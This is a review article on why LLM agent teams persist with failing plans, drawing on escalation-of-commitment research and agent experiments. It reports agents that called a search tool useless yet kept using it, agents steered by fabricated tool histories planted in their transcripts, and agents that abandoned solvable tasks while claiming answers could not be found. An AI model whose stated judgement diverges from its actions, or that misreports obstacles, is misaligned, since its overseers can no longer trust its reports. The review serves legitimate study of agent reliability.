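# How authority structure in LLM agent teams affects persistence in failing plans

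## What counts as persistence in a failing plan, and who may end it

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly reading an observation, reasoning about it and taking an action, usually with tools and some form of memory. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a multi-agent system as one that divides the work among several such agents, which coordinate toward one objective. A small software team, for example, might have a planner, a coder and a tester. Agents often coordinate through a blackboard, a shared record of work that each agent reads and adds its own output to.

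LLM agent teams differ in their authority structure, which sets who may propose, reject, order revision, decide and stop. In a flat team, all members have equal rights and settle matters by consensus or vote. In a leader-led team, one agent has a right that the others lack, such as making the final decision. In a team with rotating roles, such a right passes from one agent to another during the task. The authority structure may affect how likely a team is to continue with a plan it should drop. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, found that LLM agents often keep using computation on runs that are already bound to fail. Simple probes of a model's internal activations could predict the eventual failure from the first round of interaction.

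Researchers have studied a similar problem in human organisations since the late 1970s, as *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) recounts. They call it escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of earlier investment in it or responsibility for it. Collective persistence is a broader term because it does not specify a cause. It covers any case in which a team continues with a plan after the evidence available to it favours stopping. Evidence counts as available if any member has it, so a team that continues with a failing plan is persisting even if only its tester has seen the failures and never reports them.

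### When continuing is a mistake

Whether a team should continue depends on what lies ahead of it. Write *p* for the chance that the plan succeeds, *V* for what success is worth, *c* for the cost still to come, and *A* for the net value of the best alternative use of the effort. The team should continue only if

*p* × *V* − *c* > *A*.

Suppose a team has spent 8 units, needs 4 more to finish, and will earn 10 if the plan works. Stopping is worth nothing, so *A* is zero. If the chance of success is 20%, the expected benefit is 2, so continuing is worth 2 − 4 = −2 and the team should stop. If the chance is 60%, continuing is worth 6 − 4 = +2 and the team should persist. At 40%, continuing and stopping are worth the same.

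The 8 units are a sunk cost, a past expense that no present choice can recover, so they are left out of the calculation. In the 60% case, continuing is the right decision even though the whole venture costs 12 units for an expected benefit of 6, which nobody would have agreed to at the start. Stopping now fixes the loss at 8, while continuing lowers the expected loss to 6. Continuing at 20% is the wrong decision even if the team happens to win.

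The alternative to continuing a plan may have value of its own. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) had managers choose between keeping a disappointing product on the market and putting its assets to another use. The right choice was the one with the higher expected value. If our team could net 1 unit elsewhere, it would need at least a 50% chance of success to justify continuing.

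All this assumes that somebody can estimate *p* and *c*, which LLM agents do poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five frontier models and asked them at each turn either to give a range for the budget they still needed or to declare the task impossible. In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, predicted feasibility stayed above 70% even after 60% of the budget was gone. An agent that puts its chance of success at, for example, 60% when it is really 20% can apply the rule correctly and still persist. Cutting runs short on an "impossible" verdict saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

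### The pull of past spending

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that moves step by step toward a reward, incurs a cost at each step, and may stop at any point. A biased agent that quits feels a cost of λ times the sunk cost, where λ ≥ 0 measures the strength of the bias. The agent therefore continues only if the expected payoff of going on exceeds −λ × (sunk cost).

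If λ is 0.3, quitting feels like a loss of 2.4 to the team that has spent 8 units. Continuing at a 20% chance is worth −2, so the biased team prefers to go on. It would accept any chance above 16%, while an unbiased team would require 40%. The gap widens with each failure. If the team spends the 4 units, fails, and faces the same offer again, its sunk cost is 12, the felt loss from quitting is 3.6, and it would accept any chance above 4%.

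Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a slot machine that pays $10 one time in three and costs $3 for the first round and $4 for the second. An unbiased player plays once. A player with a λ of one third who loses the first round feels that quitting would cost $1, and so plays again at an expected loss of 67 cents. They call this player naive because it plans as though its later choices will be unbiased. A sophisticated player foresees that it would play the second round, calculates an expected loss of 11 cents for the whole game, and does not play at all, although a single round would have been a good bet. The naive agent's losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, while the sophisticated agent tends to give up on things worth doing.

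Past spending is sometimes informative. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in a project of unknown length, the time already invested can hint at how much remains. Eight units without a result may be a good reason to lower *p* or raise *c*, so an agent that mentions past costs is not necessarily biased. The model describes a single decision maker and does not specify whose spending counts in a team. An agent that joins late has spent nothing itself, but it can read about the 8 units in the shared record and may still weigh them.

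### Four causes of the same behaviour

Suppose an observer sees the planner, coder and tester continue with a plan that has a 20% chance of success. Sunk-cost bias, conformity, a shared error or a failure to notice the bad news would each explain it. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

To detect sunk-cost bias, an experimenter holds the forecast fixed and changes only the amount spent, say from 8 units to none, while making clear that the history carries no information about the odds. If the team continues after spending 8 units but stops after spending none, the spending caused it to persist. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, a review of human individuals and groups, call this a sin of commission, meaning the use of a cue that ought to be irrelevant. Its counterpart, a sin of omission, is the neglect of a cue that ought to matter. To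 test for it, the experimenter changes the bad news, and a team that behaves the same with and without that news has failed to use it.

An agent can recognise bad news and still fail to act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. After each result, they asked the agent whether it was useful, using a scratch copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again so that the question could not affect its behaviour. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet even after five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven models rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. A mistaken belief that more searching would help did not explain this. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own stated odds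 favoured answering at once. Studies of persistence therefore have to record an agent's judgement of the evidence separately from its next action.

Conformity is a change in an agent's stated answer caused by others' answers and not by new evidence. To detect it, each agent's answer must be collected privately before any discussion. A tester that privately answers "stop", then switches after seeing two votes for "continue" with no new evidence, has conformed. The switch may be ordinary learning if the votes came with a fact the tester lacked.

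When agents share an error, an observer won't see any of them switch positions, because they agree on continuing from the outset. Their agreement comes from having the same model, prompt or history, but it looks like confirmation. An experimenter can expose this by swapping in an agent built on another model, or by giving the raw evidence to a fresh agent without the team's history, and checking whether the agreement holds. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) expect independent agents with correlated errors to produce a confidently wrong consensus, and debating agents to converge too early on a plausible wrong answer.

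People persist longer with a losing course they chose themselves than with one somebody assigned to them. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) attributes this to the fact that people who choose a course usually like it better. Participants who preferred a course but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it, and responsibility had no further effect. A successor that shares its predecessor's opinion of a plan may therefore persist just as long, even though it has no earlier decision to justify. If persistence stays the same after a handover, that does not show that the first agent was unbiased.

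Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe how to distinguish three possible explanations for persistence. Involvement in the first decision might directly make the decision maker more likely to continue, or it might distort how they read the new information. Initial optimism might also distort that reading, even without involvement. A researcher has to vary involvement and initial beliefs separately, then measure beliefs again after the bad news arrives. If involvement still predicts continuing when updated beliefs are equal, its effect is direct.

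### Who may do what

Economists divided up decision rights long before there were agent teams. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split the decision process into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring, and argued that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions keep the first and third apart from the second and fourth. For persistence a slightly different list is handier:

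- the right to propose a course of action;
- the right to reject a piece of work;
- the right to order its revision;
- the right to decide between courses;
- the right to stop.

In a flat team, every member may propose, but no member can exercise any of the other four rights alone. A leader-led team reserves at least one right for one agent. Which right it reserves matters a good deal, because a leader that can order revisions may still be unable to stop the project. Rotation changes only who holds the reserved right.

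Authority is easy to confuse with communication topology, which is who can send messages to whom, and with the decision rule, which is how members' views become the team's choice. In the earlier example of the planner, coder and tester, the test results have turned bad. In private, the planner favours continuing, while the coder and tester favour stopping. All three can message each other and hold equal rights.

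Suppose a team has a planner, a coder and a tester. After the tester reports bad results, the tester and coder vote to drop the plan, and the planner votes to continue. Under majority rule, the team stops. If dropping a plan requires unanimity, the team continues, though only the decision rule has changed. If the team keeps majority rule but loses the link between tester and coder, the coder never learns of the bad results and sides with the planner. The team then continues by two votes to one because its topology changed. If the link is restored and the planner gains the right to send any report back for revision, messages flow as before and the majority still rules, but the planner can delay the vote while the tester reworks a report that was already correct. These settings overlap when a decision rule makes the leader's word final, because that rule also gives the leader the right to decide.

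Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make the same separation in their specification of team designs, and observe that a team under an orchestrator (an agent that divides up the work and integrates the results) can have exactly the same topology as a team of mutual critics. Other work tends not to separate the settings. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats equal authority as part of communication structure. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a case where the settings do change together, in which a leader fails, another agent takes over, and all the former subordinates link to the new leader.

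*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) comes close to varying only authority between two teams. Both teams have the same five roles, worker prompts, tools, models and communication links, and both work through a blackboard. The manager in the flat team may only comment, while the manager in the other team may reject a worker's output and require a revision, at most twice per run. The teams also differ in two other ways. The stronger manager reads the whole blackboard rather than only the latest output, and it can end the run, whereas the flat team's run ends after the critic has spoken.

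The right to stop can also lie outside the team, in the software that runs it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a stopping rule into their agents' prompts, and the agents followed it partly or not at all. When the software instead left answering as the only option after five useless results, stopping did follow the evidence. A right to stop that exists only in a prompt may be weaker than the team's formal structure suggests.

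### Measures, and what "amplifies" means

Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, supplies measures for what interaction does to a team's first opinion. The initial majority is the majority among the agents' independent first answers. Majority lock-in is the share of cases in which the final answer equals that initial majority. Recovery is the share of wrong initial majorities that interaction repairs, and breakage is the share of correct ones that it spoils. Together they give the gain over a simple vote:

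gain = P(initial majority wrong) × recovery − P(initial majority right) × breakage.

Suppose a team judges 100 plans and its initial majority is right about 70 of them. If recovery is 20% and breakage is 10%, discussion corrects 6 of the 30 wrong verdicts but overturns 7 of the 70 correct ones, so the team would have done better to keep its initial majority verdicts. If the initial majority had been right about only 50 plans, discussion at the same rates would have corrected 10 verdicts and overturned 5 correct ones.

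Lock-in in the first case is 87%, because 13 verdicts changed. That figure alone is neither good nor bad, because a team should keep a correct majority verdict. The relevant measure of persistence is recovery on failing plans, counted separately from sound plans that the team wrongly meant to drop. Kwak's tasks were questions with fixed answers and no mounting expense, so his results bear on persistence only by inference.

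A claim that a team "amplifies" a bias needs a stated baseline. Kerr and colleagues define relative bias as the group's bias minus the individual's, and found that neither is consistently larger. For agent teams, the single agent is only one possible baseline. In a hypothetical example, one agent alone continues a failing plan in 60% of cases. An independent majority vote of three such agents would continue in about 65%, if their errors were unrelated. A flat team that discusses the plan continues in 70%, and a leader-led team in 67%. The leader-led team then amplifies the single agent's bias and slightly exceeds the independent vote, but continues the failing plan less often than the flat team. Kwak therefore compares results with both the independent vote and undirected discussion, and treats the comparison with undirected discussion as the stricter test of whether leadership adds anything.

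If a leader reads more of the record than its peers would, or has better tools, a difference between the teams in any of these comparisons may come from that advantage rather than from the leader's authority. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore hold the model, tools, prompt template and question set constant across their designs. They let total computation vary, on the grounds that a team that passes work through several stages will naturally use more.

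## How a single agent comes to stay with a failing plan

Each agent in a team has its own tendency to continue or abandon a failing plan. In experiments on single agents, this tendency depends heavily on how the agent encounters the failure. An agent that reads a short business case with clearly bad results usually moves its money elsewhere. It is more likely to continue when it is partway through a long run of failed work, or when its role gives it a reason to.

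### Bad results in a business case

The classic human experiment on escalation of commitment tests whether people put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, played a financial executive in an adapted version of this experiment. In half the runs, the agent gave $10 million to one of two divisions, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first choice. There were 500 runs for each combination of who made the first choice and whether the results were good or bad.

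After bad results, the agent gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited that choice. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The results mattered far more than responsibility did, and responsibility for a bad result slightly reduced funding, whereas in people it increases funding. In the 500 runs where the agent's own choice had gone badly, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

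The responsible agent also read that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. The newcomer faced no such pressure, which may explain why the responsible agent withdrew slightly more. The first $10 million was the same in every run, so the experiment varied who had made the choice but not how much the company had spent.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, short cases about projects with poor prospects, with or without a sentence about money already invested. The sunk-cost effect is the difference in how often the agent chose to continue with and without that sentence. Because descriptions of the famous experiments are probably in models' training data, Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the case was a textbook one or newly invented. He also gave the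 agent an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none, which made 12 combinations with 160 responses in each.

The effect was zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in either direction in the other three. In humans it is about 35 points. Naming the experiment did not produce the effect, although doing so in a separate conformity test made the same model follow an obviously wrong majority. Bose also cites tests on eight models that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects.

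This result has limited generality because the model was told that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. In the earlier example of a team that had spent 8 units, a biased team and an unbiased one would choose differently only if the chance of success lay between 16% and 40%. If the prompt makes the plan sound hopeless, a biased agent will stop just as an unbiased one would, so the measured effect will be zero. Bose's test shows that gpt-oss-120B does not put more money into a plan it has been told is bad, but it does not show what the model would do with an uncertain one.

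An adviser has less reason than an investor to defend the original choice. In a second experiment with o4-mini, a vice-president who had made the first investment alone asked the agent about his plan for the next $20 million. After bad results, the agent endorsed reinvesting in the same division in none of 500 runs, but it endorsed moving the money to the other division in only 63 of 500. After good results, it endorsed staying with the recovering division in 28 runs and leaving it in 429, which makes little sense as a judgement of prospects. The paper also calls these figures support for the vice-president's plan in one place and support for escalation in another, so they are hard to interpret. An agent that rejects almost every plan after bad news would also never endorse reinvesting. In a team, such an agent would vote against continuing the failing plan and then against its replacement.

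### When the role gives a reason to persist

In another experiment in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, the same model, o4-mini, behaved very differently when the prompt gave it a personal stake. It was cast as a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was in decline while a competing one gained momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Asked to divide $50 million between the two divisions, the agent gave the failing one an average of 68.95%, and at least 60% in 97% of the 2,000 runs.

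The experiment had no version without these pressures, and the researchers compared the result only with an even split, so we can't tell which pressure mattered or how much they mattered together. In the first experiment, the responsible agent gave the failing division 23% of the money, but this is only a rough comparison because the case and the sums were different.

The large allocation may make sense for the character, because his stock options make success worth more to him than to the company, which raises *V* in the rule for when to continue. The prompt also asked the agent to weigh the decision as a leader concerned with sunk costs, reputation and legacy, so it may have been playing the part well rather than misjudging the odds. Both behaviors would be a problem for a team. If a planner's prompt describes it as the long-time champion of a plan, it may defend that plan against teammates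 that run on the same model.

### A transcript of failed work

A working agent's context fills up with its own earlier actions and their results, and seldom contains a tidy case with a forecast. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a history like this keeps an agent on the wrong path. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each with one question and at most a few dozen short documents. In one world, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Four documents led from the event to the delegation that supplied its curator, then to the curator, and then to the laboratory she founded. A false trail began with the event's organising committee and ended at an unrelated company.

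Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten invented steps along the false trail into its history, formatted as its own searches and their results. They then asked it to continue from there. For comparison, they gave it a history of the same format and length whose searches led toward neither trail. The agent could then make up to 12 tool calls to search and read. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

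With no history, all nine models in this test found the right trail every time, and with the neutral history, eight of them still did. Ten steps of dead-end work reduced switching in eight of the nine. In seven of those eight, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points. It was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 points for Claude Opus 5, which never made a search that reached the right trail in 30 of the 200 worlds. Both models are much newer than o4-mini. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, fell from 87% with the neutral history to 23.5%, and two dead-end steps were enough to produce a large drop. MiniMax M2.5 did not change. Claude Fable 5 could not take this test because its safety filters block fabricated tool histories.

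A transcript affects the agent even though a sentence about past spending does not. The sentence adds one fact to a decision the prompt has already laid out. The agent sees the options and the forecast, is asked whether to continue, and can set the old cost aside, as textbooks advise. The transcript works less directly. A language model produces each action as a continuation of the text so far, so ten searches along one trail make another more likely. The transcript also supplies the names that go into the next query, and most of them belong to the wrong trail. Nobody asks the agent whether it should change course, so it may never compare continuing with stopping. Even when somebody asks, the answer may not affect the next action, as Zhang and colleagues found with agents that called a search tool useless and kept using it.

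This explanation is an inference from behaviour, but some of Xiao and Yu's comparisons support it. An equally long neutral history had little effect, so length alone is not the cause. When they presented identical steps as notes, described as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in switching. This counts against the idea that the agent is defending its own choice, and suggests that a new agent could also persist with the plan after reading its predecessor's record. However, the notes were one-line summaries rather than full transcripts, and the request to continue "from where you left off" could also sound like an instruction to keep following the plan.

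An agent may be more likely to leave a false trail when it did the earlier work itself than when that work was inserted. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu rigged the agent's first five searches to favour the false trail instead of inserting any work. In runs that then reached a normal search, nine of the ten models switched between 78% and 99% of the time. But many runs ended before that point, including seven in eight of Qwen3-Next's, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

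### Evidence the agent never looks for

An agent can also stay with a wrong idea because it stops finding evidence against it. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' searches found documents supporting the right answer much less often. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion, and a keyword search returns documents that contain the name.

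Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 failed at a later stage. They opened the contrary documents about as often as before but gave the wrong answer more often. Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss. These effects may come from trust in the user as much as from attachment to a hypothesis. But a confident suggestion from a teammate could plausibly have the same effect.

The remedy's effect also depended on the model. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna and 40 points for Sol. But it lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though that model opened more of the contrary documents.

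### Progress that switching would destroy

Abandoning a plan often means losing progress. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with a game originally designed for people. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each full net earns a point. Each turn offers different amounts of each animal. Taking the same animal as before adds to the net, but switching to another discards the earlier catch. The amounts change gradually and sometimes jump, so giving up a half-full net is often the better choice.

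The effort spent half-filling a net is a sunk cost, but it also leaves the player with less to collect. To account for this, the analysis uses a model that looks ahead through the possible outcomes at each turn and calculates how much the player would gain by abandoning the current goal. The indifference point is the gain at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is zero for an optimal player, positive for one that stays too long, and negative for one that switches too early.

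| Player | Indifference point (mean) | Nets filled (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No finite value | Fewer than humans |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Each model played 40 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only ten of them, and only once in each. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to behave like people, switched too early, although it also often gave invalid answers and had to try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as humans. Qwen3 filled fewer nets, partly because it switched to worse alternatives. A team correcting such an agent would need to improve which plan it switches to as well as how readily it switches.

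The human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort and might do better with more.

An agent's persistence can also depend on how the task is described. In the main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues, players chose which potions to learn to brew. Sonnet 4.5 picked the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time but got the recipe right on only 7% of turns. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the structure the same, its success rate rose to 45%. The newer GPT-5.4, playing the potion game through a web page as a person would, also tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked.

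### Repeating failed actions

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments whose rules they must discover. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but a light may respond only when certain others are on or off. In another, it must install compatible versions of software packages without seeing which ones depend on each other. The researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13 of them, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they had not worked. In 38, including some of those 13, it settled too early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. Only two runs showed an inability to plan.

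Models that spent more of their actions on immediate, unproductive repetition also succeeded less often. The repetition and the failures may both come from not understanding the environment, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved every light puzzle when given the rules but only 44% without them. The correlation therefore does not show that repetition caused the failures. Although the prompts kept past actions and feedback, they also left out the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent could not look up why it had rejected an idea.

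Shortening the history helped up to a point. On the software task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 66% of runs with up to 200 turns of history, 77% with 100 turns, and 71% with 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of reasoning over a very long memory. The results also fit the idea that old failures in the transcript make an agent perform worse, and that too short a history leaves out information it needs.

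### Quitting too early

Some agents have the opposite problem and give up on tasks that can be solved. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks, each requiring a chain of at least five tool calls. Agents had to search for suitable tools among 1,665 and had up to 100 turns. Every task was solvable, and the prompt included this information. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks, using 23 turns on average. Excluding failures caused by problems with the interaction itself, 77.3% of its failures ended with a statement that it could not find or verify the answer. This share rose to 80.6% when the researchers disabled some of the tools but left at least one workable route.

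GPT-5.4 gave up on the task, but often only after persisting too long with a bad plan. In 72.4% of its failed runs, it made some progress, took a step that led nowhere, and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed in detail, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of such unproductive steps. The best alternative, *A* in the rule for continuing, was another route to the same goal, which the agent overlooked. A team that records only whether its members give up would miss this, because an agent can stay with a plan too long and still give up on the task too early in the same run.

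Other models' failed runs ended differently. Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching without taking a decisive step in 90.8% of its failed runs. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong answer in 81.7% of its failed runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 58.8%. These patterns stayed largely the same with tools disabled, so in a team that mixes models, one agent could keep searching at a dead end where another would give a wrong answer.

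Error messages only partly kept agents from continuing with a failing plan. When a broken tool returned an error message, the agents never used that message as data in a later call, but they sometimes kept looking for tools that would follow on from the broken one. When the tool returned a false value without warning, GPT-5.4 used the value in a later call 55.9% of the time, building on a failure it had not noticed.

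Liu and colleagues also tried making agents persist by telling them to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. With tools disabled, most models gained less than 5 percentage points. A real team could not use this method as it stands, because someone would have to know that the answer was wrong. Encouraging an agent to continue is unlikely to help much unless it is also given a different approach to try.

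## What human groups do with a failing project

Psychologists have studied how groups of people decide whether to continue a failing project, the same choice the planner, coder and tester face. A few experiments vary how a group makes decisions and measure whether it persists with a failing plan. The results are only indirect evidence about LLM teams, because some causes of human persistence may be absent in agents.

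### Staw's investment experiment

The business case that o4-mini played as a financial executive goes back to the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Staw told Rice that he began using the term "escalation of commitment" to help explain growing American involvement in Vietnam, according to Rice's critical history of the field, *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (2010).

In 1976, Staw gave the original version of the task to 240 students. Half of them made the first $10 million choice themselves, and the other half inherited it. He fixed the later results in advance, so that the chosen division either recovered or kept losing while the other division did the opposite.

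Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million. Both groups saw the same figures, so the division's prospects could not explain the gap. Staw attributed it to self-justification, in which people put more money into a failure in order to show that their first decision was right.

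Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran it in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw. Participants gave more to a division that had recovered than to one that was still losing, and who had chosen the division made no detectable difference (p = 0.83). Responsibility also had no detectable effect specifically after bad results (p = 0.70 for the interaction). The public record of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists this failure and one mixed result for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

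Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish version because they thought it mixed two effects. If people escalate to stay consistent with reasons they have given, the omission could have removed part of the cause. This may matter for agents, because a planner agent usually writes down its reasons and its teammates read them in the shared record.

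The replications also weaken the contrast between people and o4-mini. Like the model, the Polish participants responded to a division's results and not to who had chosen it, but their response was much weaker. Whether the results were good or bad explained about 1.6% of the variation in how much they gave.

### Groups compared with individuals

Researchers disagree about whether spreading responsibility across a group makes it more or less likely to persist with a failing project. Glen Whyte, who studied escalation in the early 1990s, argued that members who share the blame for a bad decision have less need to defend it. By Rice's account, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) held instead that people who cannot be blamed individually take bigger risks, such as putting more money into a failing project.

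The disagreement matters for authority structure because a team with a leader concentrates responsibility in one member. If people escalate their commitment to justify themselves, a leader who chose the plan should persist longer than a group of equals would. If accountability makes people careful, the leader should stop sooner.

In experiments, groups as well as individuals escalate their commitment to failing projects. Bazerman and his co-authors found that both groups and individuals invested more later when they were responsible for the first decision. Rutledge, in *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, also found that groups escalate when they are responsible for the earlier investment. In *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (1998), Smith, Tindale and Steiner found the sunk-cost effect in both individuals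 and groups.

It is less settled whether groups escalate more than individuals. Whyte's 1993 experiment found that groups escalated more often and more severely. In an interview for the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, psychologist Donald Hantula said that groups of business students also persisted more than individuals did, and that it made no difference whether the members had worked together before. But in experiments by Allan Teger, which Rice also covers, men escalated more than women when they decided alone, and women escalated more when they decided in groups. The group effect therefore varied with the members, which makes it hard to generalize.

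Whyte gave two reasons why groups might do worse. Discussion tends to strengthen whatever view most members held at the start, which psychologists call group polarisation. Members who disagree also face pressure to go along with the majority, even when they know the majority is wrong. Neither process inherently favours continuing. Jeffrey Taliaferro, a political scientist cited by Rice, pointed out that a group inclined to cut back may talk itself into stopping altogether.

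Simple voting has the same property. In the earlier example, where one agent would continue a failing plan in 60% of cases, three such agents voting independently would continue it in about 65%. If each would continue in only 40% of cases, the vote would continue in about 35%. Whether the group does better or worse than its members therefore depends on whether most of them lean the right way. Experiments with different tasks and participants could reach opposite conclusions about groups and both be correct.

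Smith, Tindale and Steiner found that majorities favouring the sunk-cost error had more power in their groups than minorities that reasoned correctly. In an arithmetic problem, one member with the right answer can often convince the others because they can check it. But a member who argues for ignoring past spending has to overcome the equally familiar idea that stopping would waste the money. Smith and her co-authors concluded that both ideas influenced the groups' decisions.

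Suppose a group has three members who would each continue a failing project in 40% of cases, and that a majority for continuing always wins. About 43% of such groups will have two votes for stopping and one for continuing. If the lone member persuades the others in a fifth of these groups, the share of all groups that continue rises from 35% to about 44%. The group is then more likely to continue than a single member is, even though each member would stop in 60% of cases.

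Hantula also reported that groups escalated more when their members' individual choices differed more from the group's decision. Groups might be overriding sensible members, but the pattern might also be partly arithmetic, because a group that escalates far beyond what its members would have done alone will always show a large difference.

### Self-justification and loss framing

Whyte used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, to explain how people could escalate without needing to justify themselves. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who already counts the project as a loss may therefore prefer to gamble on recovering the money rather than accept a certain loss, even when the gamble is worse on average.

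The team that has spent 8 units ends 8 down if it stops. If it spends 4 more, it ends 2 down when the plan works and 12 down when it fails. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the pain of stopping is √8, or about 2.83, and continuing hurts less on average whenever the chance of success is above about 31%. An unbiased team would continue only if that chance were above 40%.

Suppose a newcomer takes over and counts gains and losses only from today. Stopping leaves the newcomer at zero, success brings a gain of 6, and failure brings a loss of 4. If the same square-root curve applies to gains, the newcomer would need a chance of success of about 45% to continue. The money and the odds are the same as for the old team, but the newcomer is more cautious because the reference point has changed.

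The two accounts therefore differ on what people who inherit a failing project will do. Self-justification predicts that they will not escalate, since they have no earlier decision of their own to defend, while loss framing predicts that they will if they regard the money already spent as their loss. In Whyte's 1993 study, participants who had inherited the earlier decision also escalated, and he concluded that self-justification was not necessary for escalation.

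That conclusion is compatible with self-justification adding to the effect, and it does not establish that loss framing was the cause. People who inherited the plan may simply have liked it, which fits the preference-based explanation discussed earlier. Rice also objects to Whyte's Vietnam example, in which President Johnson escalated a war his predecessors had begun. Rice argues that leaders who take over a problem often promise to fix it, and that they become responsible for it themselves after their first new investment.

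Rutledge's experiment with groups gives each account some support. Groups escalated when they were responsible for the first decision, but less so when the information was framed positively. According to Rice's summary, negative framing could also lead groups without that responsibility to escalate.

Whyte expected an individual to escalate less if a group had made the first decision. Rice argues that under majority rule, members who voted for the plan may feel as responsible as if they had chosen it alone. How much a group decision reduces its members' sense of responsibility may therefore depend on the decision rule.

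### Who has to agree

In two experiments, Kameda and Sugimori (1993, *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making*) told three-person groups to make an initial decision either by majority or unanimously. The groups that had to agree unanimously became entrapped more often, meaning that they kept to the course they had chosen.

Kameda and Sugimori assigned the rule for the initial decision, so it affected persistence through how the group committed to the plan. Under majority rule, a group can adopt a plan while one member still opposes it, and that member has no past vote to defend if the plan fails, whereas under unanimity every member has endorsed it. This differs from the earlier example, in which a team needs unanimity to drop a plan, so one member can keep it going.

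The difference seemed to come from how similar the members' opinions were when the discussion began, and from a norm of rationalisation, a shared habit of finding reasons for what the group had already decided. The result comes closer than most to showing that a formal rule affects persistence. But both kinds of group were flat, with equal rights for all members, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about leaders.

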